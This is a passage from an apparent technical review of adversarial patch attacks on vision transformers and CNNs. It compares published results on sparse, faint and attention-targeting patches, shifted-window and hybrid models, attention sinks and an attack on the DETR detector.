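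More recent work confirms that plain transformers are still easy to break, but doesn't show whether CNNs would do better. *STRAP-ViT*, a 2026 paper about a defence, used Brown and colleagues' method to reduce an undefended ViT-B/16 to about 3% accuracy, with square patches measuring 40 to 50 pixels a side, or 3% to 5% of a standard image. The transformers Kumar and Agarwal tested did much better than the CNNs, but only against patches transferred from other CNNs.

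### When the attacker changes only part of a tile

All the attacks so far replace the whole tile. Fu and colleagues built a sparse version of Patch-Fool to find out how many pixels the attacker needs to change. It scores every pixel, changes only the highest-scoring ones, and optimises the scores and pixel values together. The experimenter limits the share of the image's pixels that may change and the number of tiles they may come from.

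A 224 by 224 image has 50,176 pixels, so 0.05% of the image is about 25 pixels, or about a tenth of a tile.

| Pixels changed, share of image | Perturbation density in the tile | DeiT-small | ResNet-50 | DeiT-base | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 10% | 68.99% | 57.01% | 72.96% | 58.57% |
| 0.10% | 20% | 59.74% | 48.96% | 65.26% | 48.12% |
| 0.30% | 59% | 26.84% | 30.69% | 41.23% | 29.89% |
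| 0.40% | 78% | 16.63% | 26.52% | 32.13% | 25.12% |

DeiT-small is 12 points more accurate than ResNet-50 at a density of 10%, but 10 points less accurate at 78%. ResNet-50 loses accuracy early and then levels off, while DeiT-small keeps falling. When the attacker controls the entire tile, DeiT-small's accuracy is 6.25% and ResNet-50's is 24.00%.

Fu and colleagues conclude that perturbation density is a key factor in which family is more robust, but results for the larger pair suggest that the number of tiles matters too. With one tile, DeiT-base is still seven points ahead of ResNet-152 at a density of 78%, and the two only draw level when the whole tile changes. With two tiles, DeiT-base is already behind at a density of 59% (0.60% of the image), with 10.42% accuracy against 11.46% for ResNet-152. At the same density in one tile, it was 11 points ahead. Larger transformers still seem to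 tolerate more densely altered tiles than smaller ones.

The reverse experiment keeps the number of changed pixels fixed and spreads them out. When the attacker changes 0.30% of pixels (about 150) within one tile, ResNet-50 is slightly more accurate than DeiT-small. When the attacker can place the same number anywhere in the image (less than one per tile on average), both models lose accuracy, but the CNN loses far more. ResNet-50 falls to 0.76% and DeiT-small to 14.02%.

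Joshi and colleagues found something similar when they attacked five small squares at a time and varied the squares' size. Transformers did as well as CNNs or better when the squares were smaller than a tile, but plain transformers did worse than CNNs as the squares approached the full 16 by 16 pixels. An 8-pixel square fills at most a quarter of a tile, so this agrees with Fu and colleagues' results on density, which came from different models and a different attack.

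Joshi and colleagues report that transformers are also less robust than ResNets when 256 pixels may change anywhere in the image, but Fu and colleagues' transformers did better in that situation. Joshi and colleagues' own figures are mixed. ViT keeps 25% and ResNet-50 only 9%, but ResNet-101-D keeps 34% and DeiT III-small 4%.

#### Can we trust the sparse results?

All of these scattered-pixel numbers may be unreliable, because choosing the best 25 or 250 pixels out of 50,176 is a hard search problem. Some of the published results show that the search failed.

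Fu and colleagues' data contain one example. With 0.05% of pixels, ResNet-50's accuracy was 38.54% when the attacker could use the 32 most salient tiles, and 49.20% when the attacker could use all 196. An attacker with all 196 tiles could still use only those 32, so the best attack would leave accuracy no higher than 38.54%, and the 49.20% must be at least ten points too high. Joshi and colleagues' results contain a similar case. An attacker who can place 256 pixels freely can always arrange them in a 16 by 16 square, yet the scattered attack left ConvViT-tiny, a small hybrid model, with 18.35% accuracy, while the tile attack left it with 4.03%.

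*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) shows how much a weak attack can overstate robustness. Among several attacks that each change 50 pixels, the weakest left a standard ResNet-50 with 48.2% accuracy and the strongest left it with 2.6%. Fu and colleagues also changed 50 pixels in their 0.10% setting, and their attack left ResNet-50 with 24.16% and DeiT-small with 51.44% when any tile was allowed. The ResNet weights and the images may differ between the studies, but a better search would probably have pushed ResNet-50 much lower. It is unknown whether it would have done the same to DeiT-small, so the transformer's large lead under scattered changes could be real, or it could partly reflect a search that works better on CNNs.

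The ranking changes again among models trained to withstand scattered pixel changes. In *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025), the attacker could change 20 pixels in each of CIFAR-10's tiny images. ConvNeXt-T kept 78.6% accuracy, a small ResNet variant 63.0% and Swin-T 58.9%. The paper attributes Swin-T's result to the dataset, since transformers tend to struggle on small datasets without pretraining.

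### When the changes are faint

The mild version of Fu and colleagues' attack may alter every pixel in the tile. A limit of 8/255 means that each colour value may move up or down by at most 8 of its 255 levels, which is hard to see. With one tile, the robust accuracies were:

| Limit per colour value | DeiT-small | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 66.83% | 51.16% |
| 32/255 | 45.83% | 35.18% |
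| 128/255 | 14.50% | 24.64% |
| none | 6.25% | 24.00% |

The pattern resembles the sparse one. DeiT-small is well ahead when the changes are faint, but falls behind somewhere between 32/255 and 128/255. Beyond 128/255, ResNet-50's accuracy barely falls further, while DeiT-small loses more than half of what it has left. With more tiles, DeiT-small falls behind at fainter changes. With four, it leads by 28.33% to 15.02% at 8/255 but trails by 0.64% to 2.44% at 32/255.

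Fu and colleagues repeated the test, limiting the total size of the change instead of the change to each value, and the ranking of the two architectures reversed in the same way.

### Why do two studies disagree about faint patches?

Gu and colleagues used the same limit of 8/255 and got the opposite ranking. With one tile, the fooling rate was 4.1% for DeiT-small and 2.9% for ResNet-50. These rates may come from only 100 photographs, so that difference could easily be chance. But the gap was larger for the smaller pair of models (11.2% for DeiT-tiny, 3.1% for ResNet-18), and also for a square of 32 by 32 pixels, which covers four tiles (38.7% for DeiT-small, 20.9% for ResNet-50). So the disagreement is real, but neither paper explains it, and the explanation below is inferred from the published set-ups.

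The difference in metric is the easiest explanation to check, but it doesn't account for the disagreement. Converting Fu and colleagues' one-tile results gives fooling rates of about 16% for DeiT-small and 33% for ResNet-50, so DeiT-small is still fooled less often. Gu and colleagues' use of a shared set of images could reverse that order only if ResNet-50 correctly classified at least 60% of the images that DeiT-small gets wrong, and then misclassified all of them under attack. This is very unlikely, because image classifiers tend to get the same photographs wrong.

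Patch location probably explains some of the disagreement. Fu and colleagues attacked the most vulnerable tile, while Gu and colleagues seem to have averaged over every position, including corners where a ResNet hardly reacts. Choosing the tile should hurt the ResNet more than the transformer, which fits the disagreement. With unlimited changes, however, choosing the tile lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by only about eight points and did not change which architecture failed more often. Location might matter more for faint changes, because a weak signal in a corner may have no effect on a ResNet. We can't tell, because Fu and colleagues didn't report results for faint changes on random tiles.

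The training recipe looks like the best explanation for the difference between the two studies. Both used practically the same DeiT-small model but differently trained ResNets. Gu and colleagues retrained theirs with DeiT's recipe, including its heavy augmentation, while Fu and colleagues used the official weights. If the recipe makes a ResNet less sensitive to faint changes, the ResNet's results should differ more between the studies than DeiT's, and they do. The one-tile fooling rate in Fu and colleagues' study is about four times as high as in Gu and colleagues' for DeiT-small, and about eleven times as high for ResNet-50.

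This isn't proof, because location could produce the same imbalance. Running the mild attack on both versions of ResNet-50, once with random tiles and once with chosen ones, would separate the two explanations. If the training recipe is responsible, the transformers' lead under faint changes in Fu and colleagues' study comes more from how the official ResNets were trained than from attention.

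## How does a patch capture a transformer's attention?

A patch captures attention when its pixels give one token a key that matches the queries of most other tokens. Gu et al., Fu et al. and Lovisotto et al. all see this as a reason why whole-tile patches work so well on transformers. Attackers can capture attention this way, but it is harder to say how much of transformers' weakness to patches this explains, because ordinary attacks break many transformers without targeting attention.

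### From pixels to attention weights

When a patch exactly covers an image tile, the attacker's pixels shape both the key that draws attention to that tile's token and the value that the token passes on. In the first layer, the attacker can't change the other tokens or the learned matrices, but can look for pixels that raise the dot products between the patch's key and the other tokens' queries.

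The softmax can turn a moderate rise in these scores into near-total control. Take again a single query for which 196 of the 197 tokens have equal scores, here set to 0, and let the patch's token have a score of $z$. The attention weight on the patch's token is then

$$a(z)=\frac{e^{z}}{e^{z}+196}.$$

| Score $z$ | Weight on the patch's token | Weight left for the other 196 | Growth in weight per unit of score |
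|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 99.5% | 0.005 |
| 2 | 3.6% | 96.4% | 0.035 |
| 5 | 43% | 57% | 0.245 |
| 8 | 94% | 6% | 0.058 |

The last column is the slope of the curve, $a(1-a)$. At a score of 0, the patch's token gets the same weight as any other, and raising the score slightly barely changes that weight. The weight grows fastest at a score of about 5.3, where it passes 50%.

The weights sum to one, so whatever the patch's token gains, the others lose. Let $a_j$ and $v_j$ be the weights and values for the clean photograph, let primes mark the same quantities after the attack, and let $p$ be the patch's token. In the first layer, the output of a head for any other token changes by

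$$o'-o=\sum_j (a'_j-a_j)\,v_j \;+\; a'_p\,(v'_p-v_p).$$

The first term is the effect of shifting attention to the patch. It would exist even if the patch's value stayed the same, because the tokens that show the object now count for less. The second term is the effect of the patch's new content, and it scales with the patch's new weight. At a weight of 0.5%, the new content barely changes the average, but at 43% the same content counts about 85 times as much.

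Capturing one head doesn't erase the image, because a transformer adds each token's previous vector to the output of the attention step and has many other heads. ViT-B, the Base-size vision transformer, has 12 heads in each of its 12 layers. The attacker has to capture enough of them, and for the tokens that matter most, such as the class token. This is easier in one respect in later layers, where the other tokens have already absorbed some of the patch's content, so the attacker can influence their queries, keys and values as well.

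A patch can't change a CNN's filter weights, which are fixed, but it can increase the numbers they multiply. ResNet-50, for example, averages each feature over a 7 by 7 grid before classifying the image. If a feature is 1 at every position and a patch raises it to 100 at one of them, the average rises from 1 to about 3, and that position supplies about two thirds of the total. A patch can therefore dominate a CNN too, but the other 48 positions keep their full weight in the average, whereas a captured attention head reduces the weights of the other tokens.

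### Why an ordinary attack may miss this route

An attack that uses only the cross-entropy loss could in principle discover all this for itself, because its gradient runs through the whole model. Lovisotto and colleagues argue that it usually doesn't. They write the output of an attention head as $A(X)XW_V$, where the rows of $X$ are the tokens, $A(X)$ holds the attention weights, and $W_V$ is the learned matrix that produces the values. The tokens appear twice in this expression, so the product rule gives the gradient two terms:

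$$\nabla_X\big(A(X)\,X\,W_V\big)=\big[(\nabla_X A(X))\,X + A(X)\,\mathbf{1}_X\big]\,W_V ,$$

where $\mathbf{1}_X$ is a matrix of ones. The first term describes how the output changes because the attention weights change. The second describes how it changes because the values change, with the weights held fixed.

In six ViT and DeiT models tested on 100 ImageNet photographs, the gradient through the attention weights was typically some 20 times smaller than the gradient through the values in the first eight layers, where the median ratio of the two was between about 0.03 and 0.08. In the last layer, the median ratio was between 0.10 and 0.47.

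The attack uses only the sign of the gradient and moves every pixel by the same amount. When the gradient's two terms have opposite signs, the larger one usually sets the direction. The search therefore improves the patch's value almost as if the attention weights were constant. This may be because the weights change little with the score. In the softmax example, raising the score of an average-scoring token by one point adds only about half a percentage point of weight.

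A cross-entropy attack may still change attention. The figures are medians, so the ratio may be much larger in some heads. Lovisotto and colleagues also measured it on photographs without a patch, and the balance could shift during an attack. In the softmax example, the slope at a score of 5 is nearly 50 times the slope at 0, so if the search happened to raise the score for other reasons, changing attention further would become much easier.

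Lovisotto and colleagues also point out that the ViT models tend to have larger ratios than the DeiT models and are easier to fool. The ratios match vulnerability only roughly, since ViT-B's ratio is larger than DeiT-B's in the last layer (0.25 against 0.10) but smaller in the layer before it (0.10 against 0.19).

### When can one key match almost every query?

To capture attention across the whole image, a patch needs a key that scores highly with nearly all the queries. Lovisotto and colleagues studied when this is possible in an artificial attention layer with random tokens whose entries had mean $\mu$ and variance 1. The layer multiplied each token by $-w$ to get its query and by $w$ to get its key. The attacker could change each entry of one token by at most $\epsilon$, and succeeded if that token's attention weight was at least 0.99 for at least 95% of the queries.

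The attacker could succeed with smaller changes when the projection weights $w$ were larger, when the tokens had more dimensions, and when the inputs were further from being centred on zero. A short calculation shows how the three conditions work together. Suppose that $\mu$ is positive and the attacker lowers every entry of the token by $\epsilon$. Each of the key's $d$ entries falls by $w\epsilon$, and the average query has $-w\mu$ in every entry, so the average score rises by

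$$\Delta z=\frac{d\cdot w\mu\cdot w\epsilon}{\sqrt d}=w^2\mu\,\epsilon\sqrt d .$$

With $w=\mu=\epsilon=1$ and $d=64$, the rise is 8. In the 197-token example, that would raise the patch token's share of the attention from 0.5% to 94%. Doubling $w$ would quadruple the rise, because $w$ enters through both the queries and the keys.

If $\mu$ is zero, the average rise is also zero. The queries then point in all directions, and moving the key closer to some moves it away from others. If $\mu$ is far from zero, the queries form one cluster and the keys another, and moving a single key towards the query cluster brings it closer to all the queries.

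To test whether trained transformers meet the first of these conditions, Lovisotto and colleagues multiplied the query and key matrices together and computed the product's largest singular value, which is the most it can stretch any vector. In the first layer of a Base-size model, this value was 0.8 with random initial weights, 61 in the trained ViT-B and 175 in the trained DeiT-B. It was lower in the next layers, but in the sixth it was about 5 for ViT-B and 29 for DeiT-B, compared with 1.2 for random weights.

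The paper's argument for the other two conditions is based mostly on how the models are built. Keys and queries have many dimensions by design. The normalisation step before each attention layer usually adds learned offsets, so its output isn't centred on zero. Many implementations also add separate offsets to the queries and keys, which should have a similar effect.

This is a good explanation of why capture is possible, but it doesn't predict which model a patch will fool. DeiT-B has larger singular values than ViT-B in all six layers that Lovisotto and colleagues list, yet it was much harder to fool in their experiments.

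### Two ways to reward captured attention

If optimizing cross-entropy alone provides little incentive to change the attention weights, the attacker can add a term that rewards changing them. Fu et al. and Lovisotto et al. both did this at about the same time, but they rewarded different quantities.

Fu and colleagues' Patch-Fool rewards the attention weights themselves, after the softmax. The attacker maximises

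$$J = J_{\mathrm{CE}} + \alpha\sum_{l}\sum_{h,i} a^{(l,h,i)}_p ,$$

where $J_{\mathrm{CE}}$ is the cross-entropy loss and $a^{(l,h,i)}_p$ is the weight that token $i$ gives to the patch's token in head $h$ of layer $l$. The factor $\alpha$ is 0.002.

The two goals can conflict, because a change that attracts more attention may also make the correct class more likely. When the gradient for a layer's attention points against the cross-entropy gradient, Patch-Fool removes only the opposing part. The attack was much weaker without this correction. When Fu and colleagues just added the two losses, DeiT-base kept 63.46% accuracy with one tile attacked, compared with 22.12% under cross-entropy alone and 18.95% under the full attack. With two tiles attacked, accuracy was 16.11% when the losses were added and 1.00% under the full attack.

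Attention-Fool, the attack by Lovisotto and colleagues, rewards the scores before the softmax. For one head, the reward is the average score of the patch's key over all $n$ queries:

$$\mathcal{L}^{hl}_{kq}=\frac1n\sum_{j} B^{hl}_{jp},$$

where $B^{hl}_{jp}$ is the scaled dot product between query $j$ and the patch's key. An extra point of score always earns the same reward here. Under a reward based on the weights, that point is worth very little while the patch's token still has an average score, which is exactly when the search needs help.

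Lovisotto and colleagues combine the rewards from different heads and layers with a smooth version of the maximum, $\log\sum e^{x}$, so that the search can focus on the most vulnerable heads. They also rescale the queries and keys in each head to an average length of 1 so that scores are comparable across heads. Without this rescaling, the attack largely fails, leaving ViT-B with 81.6% accuracy, compared with 3.1% under cross-entropy alone. A second version of the reward counts only the class token's query instead of averaging over all queries.

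*Corrupting Attention* (2026) treats Patch-Fool, Attention-Fool and a later attack on detection models as one family. All three use a visible patch to create a token that draws a disproportionate share of attention, and depend on global dot-product attention.

### What Attention-Fool achieved

Lovisotto and colleagues tested Attention-Fool on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They placed a 16 by 16 pixel patch in the top left corner, where it covered exactly one image tile, and ran 250 steps of the search. They did this with and without momentum, a standard technique that averages recent gradients to keep the search from zigzagging. These are the robust accuracies, with the class-token version of the attention reward:

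| Model | No patch | Cross-entropy | With attention reward | Cross-entropy and momentum | With attention reward and momentum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 80.6% | 55.1% | – | 49.0% | – |
| ViT-T | 73.5% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| DeiT-T | 69.4% | 19.8% | 11.7% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| ViT-B | 85.0% | 13.5% | 2.6% | 3.1% | 0.1% |
| DeiT-B | 82.0% | 36.0% | 33.7% | 16.8% | 13.1% |
| ViT-B, 384-pixel input | 86.4% | 31.2% | 13.0% | 13.2% | 1.9% |
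| DeiT-B, 384-pixel input | 82.0% | 58.8% | 57.2% | 41.7% | 40.6% |

Under the full attack, ViT-B classified one image in 1,000 correctly, while ResNet-50 still classified 490 correctly. ViT-B did almost as badly with larger images, although the patch then covered only 0.17% of the input. DeiT-B resisted the attack better at both sizes. It has the same architecture as ViT-B, so the difference must come mainly from training.

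The attention reward made the attack on ViT-B much stronger, but so did momentum, which has nothing to do with attention. The reward alone lowered the model's accuracy from 13.5% to 2.6%, and momentum alone lowered it to 3.1%. Against DeiT-B, momentum lowered accuracy by 19 points, and the reward added fewer than four. Rewarding attention from all the tokens, instead of just the class token, weakened the attack on DeiT-B, raising the model's accuracy from 16.8% to 19.3%. The attention reward may therefore work partly by improving a poor search, as momentum also does.

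#### Was the comparison fair to both architectures?

Placing the patch in the corner favoured the CNN, because Gu and colleagues' position maps showed that patches fool ResNets most often near the centre of the image. When Lovisotto and colleagues moved the patch to the centre, ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 49.0% to 31.1%. The transformers' accuracy under the full attack hardly changed, at 0.2% for ViT-B and 11.7% for DeiT-B.

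The transformers also faced a loss designed for them, while ResNet-50 faced only cross-entropy. The attacker could have tried something comparable on the CNN, such as a reward for large activations in its last feature grid, but we don't know how much that would have helped. When all three models faced cross-entropy, with momentum and a central patch, ResNet-50 scored 31.1%, DeiT-B 20.9% and ViT-B 2.4%. That put DeiT-B about 10 points behind ResNet-50, compared with 36 in the headline figures, and ViT-B almost 29 points behind.

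Lovisotto and colleagues also tested Patch-Fool's attention loss under their own conditions. It reduced accuracy to 17.5% for ViT-B and 52.9% for DeiT-B, which they take as confirmation that rewarding attention after the softmax works poorly. But the attack was also weaker than cross-entropy with momentum alone, and the DeiT-B figure is much closer to what Fu and colleagues got by simply adding the losses than to the 18.95% they got with their full attack. Lovisotto and colleagues had fixed the patch's location and replaced the optimiser, and they don't mention the correction for conflicting gradients, so they may not have tested Patch-Fool at its strongest.

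The reward did little for targeted attacks. With momentum, it raised the success rate against ViT-B from 42.7% to 43.6% and against DeiT-B from 75.2% to 77.1%, but slightly lowered it against DeiT-T. Lovisotto and colleagues suspect that the two losses need a different balance here, and they tried only one target class. Another, simpler reason may be that drawing attention away from the object is enough to cause some error, but steering the model to a particular class also requires the right content in the patch.

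### Is captured attention the cause of the errors?

The large drop for ViT-B is one reason to think so. Another is that patches seem to attract attention even when they are not optimised to do so. Gu and colleagues optimised their patches with cross-entropy alone, then used saliency maps, which work for both architectures, to look for changes in what the models relied on. They measured the share of a class score's total gradient that lay inside the patch.

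When the patch covered one tile, it contained 1.98% of the gradient for the correct class in DeiT-small and 0.42% in ResNet-50. The patch covers 0.51% of the image, so its share of the gradient was almost four times its share of the area in the transformer and slightly less than its share of the area in the CNN. The single pixel with the largest gradient lay inside the patch in 8.3% of cases for DeiT-small and 0.17% for ResNet-50. The results were similar for the gradient of the wrong class the model had predicted. Attention rollout, which was also used on naturally corrupted tiles, likewise showed DeiT's attention moving towards the patch.

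So the architectures clearly differ, but 98% of DeiT-small's gradient still lay outside the patch. Gu and colleagues observe that DeiT's main focus in these maps stayed on the object. In their mathematical account of the attack, however, they describe the weight on the patch's token as close to 1 and the other weights as close to zero. The saliency maps don't show anything so extreme. The patch's share of the gradient also doesn't track how easily a model is fooled. It was only 1.04% in DeiT-tiny, yet attacking one tile fooled that model slightly more often than DeiT-small.

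Saliency is an imperfect substitute for attention, though. A gradient measures how much the output would respond to a slight change in a pixel. A patch that already holds 99% of a head's attention could have a small gradient because the softmax curve is flat there, so slight changes have little effect.

*DRIFT* (2026) measured attention weights directly in a transformer that controls a robot. The robot's instructions were to pick up a bowl, and the patch region made up 3.5% of the image tokens. Without the patch, that region received 1.7% of the attention from the word "bowl" to the image. With the patch, it received 28% to 33% over the first three steps of a failed attempt. These figures are averages over all layers and heads, so some heads may have given the patch far more. Although the model was a robot controller rather than an image classifier, the results show that a small patch can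 capture a substantial share of the attention in a real transformer.

#### What the attacks without an attention reward suggest

The main objection is that many transformers fail even when the attack isn't rewarded for capturing attention. Attacks using only cross-entropy loss cut ViT-T's accuracy to 0.1% and, with momentum, DeiT-T's to 1.5%. In Fu and colleagues' experiments, cross-entropy alone also made DeiT-small fail far more often than ResNet-50, and adding the attention reward lowered DeiT-base's accuracy by only about three more points. If capturing attention were all that mattered, rewarding it directly should have helped the attack more.

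This objection overlooks that a cross-entropy attack can also exploit attention, and Gu and colleagues' results suggest that it does. The small gain from Patch-Fool's extra reward therefore doesn't show that attention contributes little. Lovisotto and colleagues' gradient analysis, however, implies that cross-entropy attacks work mainly through the values. The two findings may be compatible. Gu and colleagues ran 10,000 steps, which is enough for even a weak gradient to have an effect. Changing a value in one layer also changes the keys in the next, so attention can shift even when the attack doesn't optimize for it.

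Stronger evidence against the simple explanation comes from experiments in which optimizing a patch to attract attention weakened the attack, as when Fu and colleagues got 63.46% by adding the losses. Lovisotto and colleagues saw the same effect when they rewarded attention in a single layer of DeiT-B. Robust accuracy was between 18.4% and 56.1%, depending on the layer, compared with 16.8% under cross-entropy alone. For ViT-B, rewarding attention in the first layer lowered accuracy to 0.0%, but rewarding it in the second left accuracy at 39.1%, so an attacker evidently gains little by attracting attention in the wrong layer.

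They also found successful attacks that barely changed attention in the last layer. This agrees with *Understanding and Defending Patched-based Adversarial Attacks for Vision Transformer* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023), which reports that patches built to attack attention are active in only a few layers. An attention map from one layer can therefore miss the capture.

Gu and colleagues base their causal conclusion partly on changes to the model. MLP-Mixer, which also cuts images into tiles but has no attention, resisted one-tile patches about as well as a ResNet, and smoothing the attention weights made DeiT harder to fool. In the most direct intervention, Lovisotto and colleagues replaced the patch's token in a detection transformer with its clean counterpart, which undid most of the damage. However, the swap appears to have restored the token's value as well as its key.

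#### High attention without any harm

Another reason for caution is that transformers often direct a great deal of attention to a few uninformative tokens, called attention sinks, even when they are not under attack. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) reports that in vision transformers these sinks form in uninformative parts of the background. Some models include extra "register" tokens that act as sinks instead, which moves the sink out of the image but does not remove it.

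Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, traced the sinks in one version of ViT-B/16 to fewer than ten neurons in the sixth layer. When they copied these neurons' highest activations to a different tile and set them to zero everywhere else, the class token's attention moved to that tile. Moving the sink to an extra token outside the image left the model's ImageNet accuracy unchanged at 71.3%. Removing the sink lowered accuracy by about 20%, so the model seems to need one somewhere.

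Jiang and colleagues then used the sinks as a defence. CLIP can misclassify an object that has another object's name written on it, and this attack worked on 50.5% of their test images. When they moved the sinks onto the written words, the success rate fell to 7.5%, about the same as when they painted over the words. The text lost most of its influence even though its tokens now had the properties that normally attract the most attention. A token that becomes a sink loses its local content, so the text no longer reaches the other tokens.

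*Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) reports something similar for models that answer questions about images. Earlier research had found that a sink's value is close to zero, so it contributes almost nothing to the average despite its large weight. In the models with full attention, removing a sink in the image changed the attention map but left the answers nearly the same.

High attention to a patch therefore does damage only if the patch's token also carries a misleading value, or if it takes weight away from tokens that the head needed. An attention map looks the same in both cases, and also when a head attends to a harmless sink. Fu and colleagues show attention maps for DeiT-small that Patch-Fool changes drastically and a faint whole-image attack hardly changes. These maps can't distinguish between the three cases, especially since Patch-Fool optimizes the patch to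 change them. It would be interesting to know whether adversarial patches activate the same few neurons that create natural sinks.

Concentrated attention may still be a sign of vulnerability. *PatchGuard* (Nafez, Koochakian and colleagues, 2025) sorted brain scans into five groups by how many tokens each token attended to in the last layer of a vision transformer. When attention was spread more widely, attacks did less damage to the model's ability to locate abnormal regions. But the attacks made faint changes to the whole image instead of using a patch, and the scans in the five groups may have differed in other ways. The paper's theoretical argument is also incomplete because it gives only an upper limit on the size of the change an attacker needs, and a higher limit doesn't guarantee that the attacker needs a larger change.

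A more decisive experiment would separate the two routes in the product rule. One could record a classifier's attention weights on clean photographs, then run the attacked versions with those weights fixed, so that only the values could change. If most predictions recovered, captured attention would have caused most of the errors. If they stayed wrong, the patch's content would be enough to cause the errors, even with only the attention its location received in the clean photographs.

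## Do local attention, hybrid designs and detection transformers share the weakness?

Some of these models share the weakness, while others resist small patches about as well as CNNs. If global dot-product attention causes the weakness, designs without it should resist patches better. The results mostly support this explanation, but each design differs from a plain transformer in several ways.

### Classifiers without global attention

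Gu and colleagues also ran their one-tile attack on a wider range of classifiers, trained under the same set-up as their DeiT and ResNet pairs. The CNNs, which included ResNet and DenseNet, all had lower fooling rates than the plain transformers. Swin, which uses local attention, did about as well as the CNNs. LeViT, a hybrid of convolutional layers and attention blocks, fell between the CNNs and the plain transformers.

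MLP-Mixer is the most useful comparison because it cuts images into tiles but has no attention. Every layer mixes information from all the tiles, using weights fixed in training instead of weights computed from queries and keys. One adversarial tile fooled Mixer-base on 31.36% of images, compared with 30.6% for ResNet-50 and 61.5% for DeiT-small. Cutting an image into tiles and letting them all influence each other in a single layer therefore doesn't by itself make a model as vulnerable as DeiT-small. Du and colleagues' tests are consistent with this, since the state-space model VMamba resisted one-tile patches well.

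The comparison with MLP-Mixer doesn't control for model size. Mixer-base has more than twice as many parameters as DeiT-small, and larger plain transformers often resist patches better than smaller ones.

The evidence on hybrids is less consistent. ConvViT-tiny, the hybrid that Joshi and colleagues attacked, did much worse against a one-tile patch than DeiT III-small, so adding convolutions to a transformer evidently doesn't guarantee protection.

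### How shifted windows limit a patch

Swin starts with tiles of 4 by 4 pixels and computes attention only within square windows of 7 by 7 tokens. Windows alone would cut each region off from its neighbours. As *CertViT* (2023) explains, Swin therefore shifts the window grid between consecutive layers, which connects neighbouring windows. It also merges tokens as it goes, so each window covers more of the image in later stages. These are the numbers for Swin-T, a small version with 12 layers, on a 224 by 224 pixel image:

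| Stage | Layers | Pixels per token side | Tokens | Windows | Pixels per window side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 3,136 | 64 | 28 |
| 2 | 2 | 8 | 784 | 16 | 56 |
| 3 | 6 | 16 | 196 | 4 | 112 |
| 4 | 2 | 32 | 49 | 1 | 224 |

Gu and colleagues conjecture that shifted-window attention is hard to manipulate with a single patch. The patch can interact only with tokens in its own window, and the shifts keep changing which tokens those are.

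The softmax arithmetic suggests a slightly different account, in which windows limit the reach of a patch but don't make attention harder to capture. A token that scores 5 higher than all the others gets 43% of the attention among 197 tokens, but 76% in a window of 49. A 16 by 16 pixel patch that lines up with Swin's 4-pixel grid also controls 16 first-stage tokens instead of one. Attention should therefore be easier to capture within a window. But a patch of this size touches at most four of the 64 windows in the first layer, so it doesn't affect tokens in the other windows at that layer.

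This protection doesn't last through the whole network. With Swin's usual shifts of three tokens, the patch can influence every token by the fifth to seventh layer of Swin-T, depending on where the patch is. Attention is global in the last two layers, as it is in every layer of a plain transformer.

Swin has other features that could explain its results. It uses smaller tiles, merges tokens, and computes its class scores from an average of the final tokens, as ResNet-50 does. It has no class token whose attention an attacker could target. Gu and colleagues used a shared training set-up, which rules out training differences as an explanation, but their comparison can't separate the effect of the windows from the effects of these other features. Training Swin twice, once with windows and once with global attention, would be a better test.

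*Random Position Adversarial Patch for Vision Transformers* (2023) found the opposite ranking, with patches that fooled a Base-size Swin notably more often than a ViT-B/16 of the same size. The patches were much larger, for example 80 by 80 pixels, or 13% of a standard image, and were pasted at random positions. A patch that large always fills at least one whole first-stage window in Swin and often several, so the windows confine it much less. A random position also rarely lines up with ViT's 16-pixel tiles, which may have weakened the attack on ViT. Swin's good results may therefore apply only to small patches.

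### The ranking also changes when the whole image changes

Fu and colleagues tested the same families with faint changes spread over the whole image. The table shows robust accuracy under three standard attacks: PGD, which takes repeated gradient steps; AutoAttack, which combines several methods; and CW, which uses a different loss. The limits assume colour values from 0 to 1, so 0.001 is about a quarter of one step on the usual 0–255 scale.

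| Model | PGD, limit 0.001 | AutoAttack, limit 0.001 | CW, limit 0.003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 35.00% | 25.42% | 13.39% |
| DeiT-small | 53.70% | 51.88% | 44.22% |
| Swin-T | 38.80% | 35.81% | 35.10% |
| LeViT-256 | 36.42% | 31.25% | 46.57% |

DeiT-small, which did badly against one-tile patches, is more robust than Swin-T under all three attacks. LeViT-256 is weaker than DeiT-small under PGD and AutoAttack but slightly stronger under this CW attack. The larger LeViT-384 was more robust than DeiT-base in all three of Fu and colleagues' CW tests. The evidence that local features make transformers more vulnerable is therefore stronger for Swin than for LeViT.

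Shao and colleagues also conclude that shifted windows reduce robustness to whole-image attacks. At the weakest setting they tested, PGD left Swin-B with 38.8% accuracy and a ViT-B/16 with 63.4%. However, this ViT was trained with a method designed to make models less sensitive to small changes in their weights, so the windows may not be responsible for the whole gap.

Swin's windows can confine damage from a small patch, but an attack that changes every pixel alters every window, so it makes sense that Swin loses its advantage here. This doesn't explain why Swin does worse than DeiT. Shao and colleagues attribute that to low-level features, such as edges and textures, which faint changes can disrupt more easily. Even among transformers, a model's ranking on faint whole-image attacks is a poor guide to how it will handle patches.

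### A remote patch against DETR

An object detector has to locate objects as well as name them. The usual measure is average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls when the detector misses objects, misplaces their boxes or reports objects that aren't there. On the COCO dataset, the main version averages over 80 kinds of object and ten thresholds for how closely a box must match the correct one.

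DETR (detection transformer) first uses a ResNet to turn the image into a grid of feature vectors. A transformer encoder takes these vectors as tokens and applies global self-attention to them. A decoder then uses a set of learned vectors, called object queries, to collect information from the encoder's tokens through cross-attention, in which the queries come from the decoder and the keys and values come from the encoder. Each object query produces either a box with a class or "no object".

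Lovisotto and colleagues attacked four DETR models on 100 COCO images. They centred a 64 by 64 pixel patch 80 pixels from the top and left edges, where it covered less than 0.64% of the image and was away from most objects. The attack tried to make DETR answer "no object" everywhere. They applied their attention reward only to the first encoder layer and ran 1,000 steps. To avoid counting objects that the patch simply covered, they ignored any box with more than half its area inside the patch. These are the average precisions:

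| CNN inside DETR | No patch | Cross-entropy | Cross-entropy and attention reward | Attention reward alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 53.00 | 34.91 | 21.03 | 29.52 |
| ResNet-50, finer grid | 54.25 | 17.67 | 7.34 | 15.03 |
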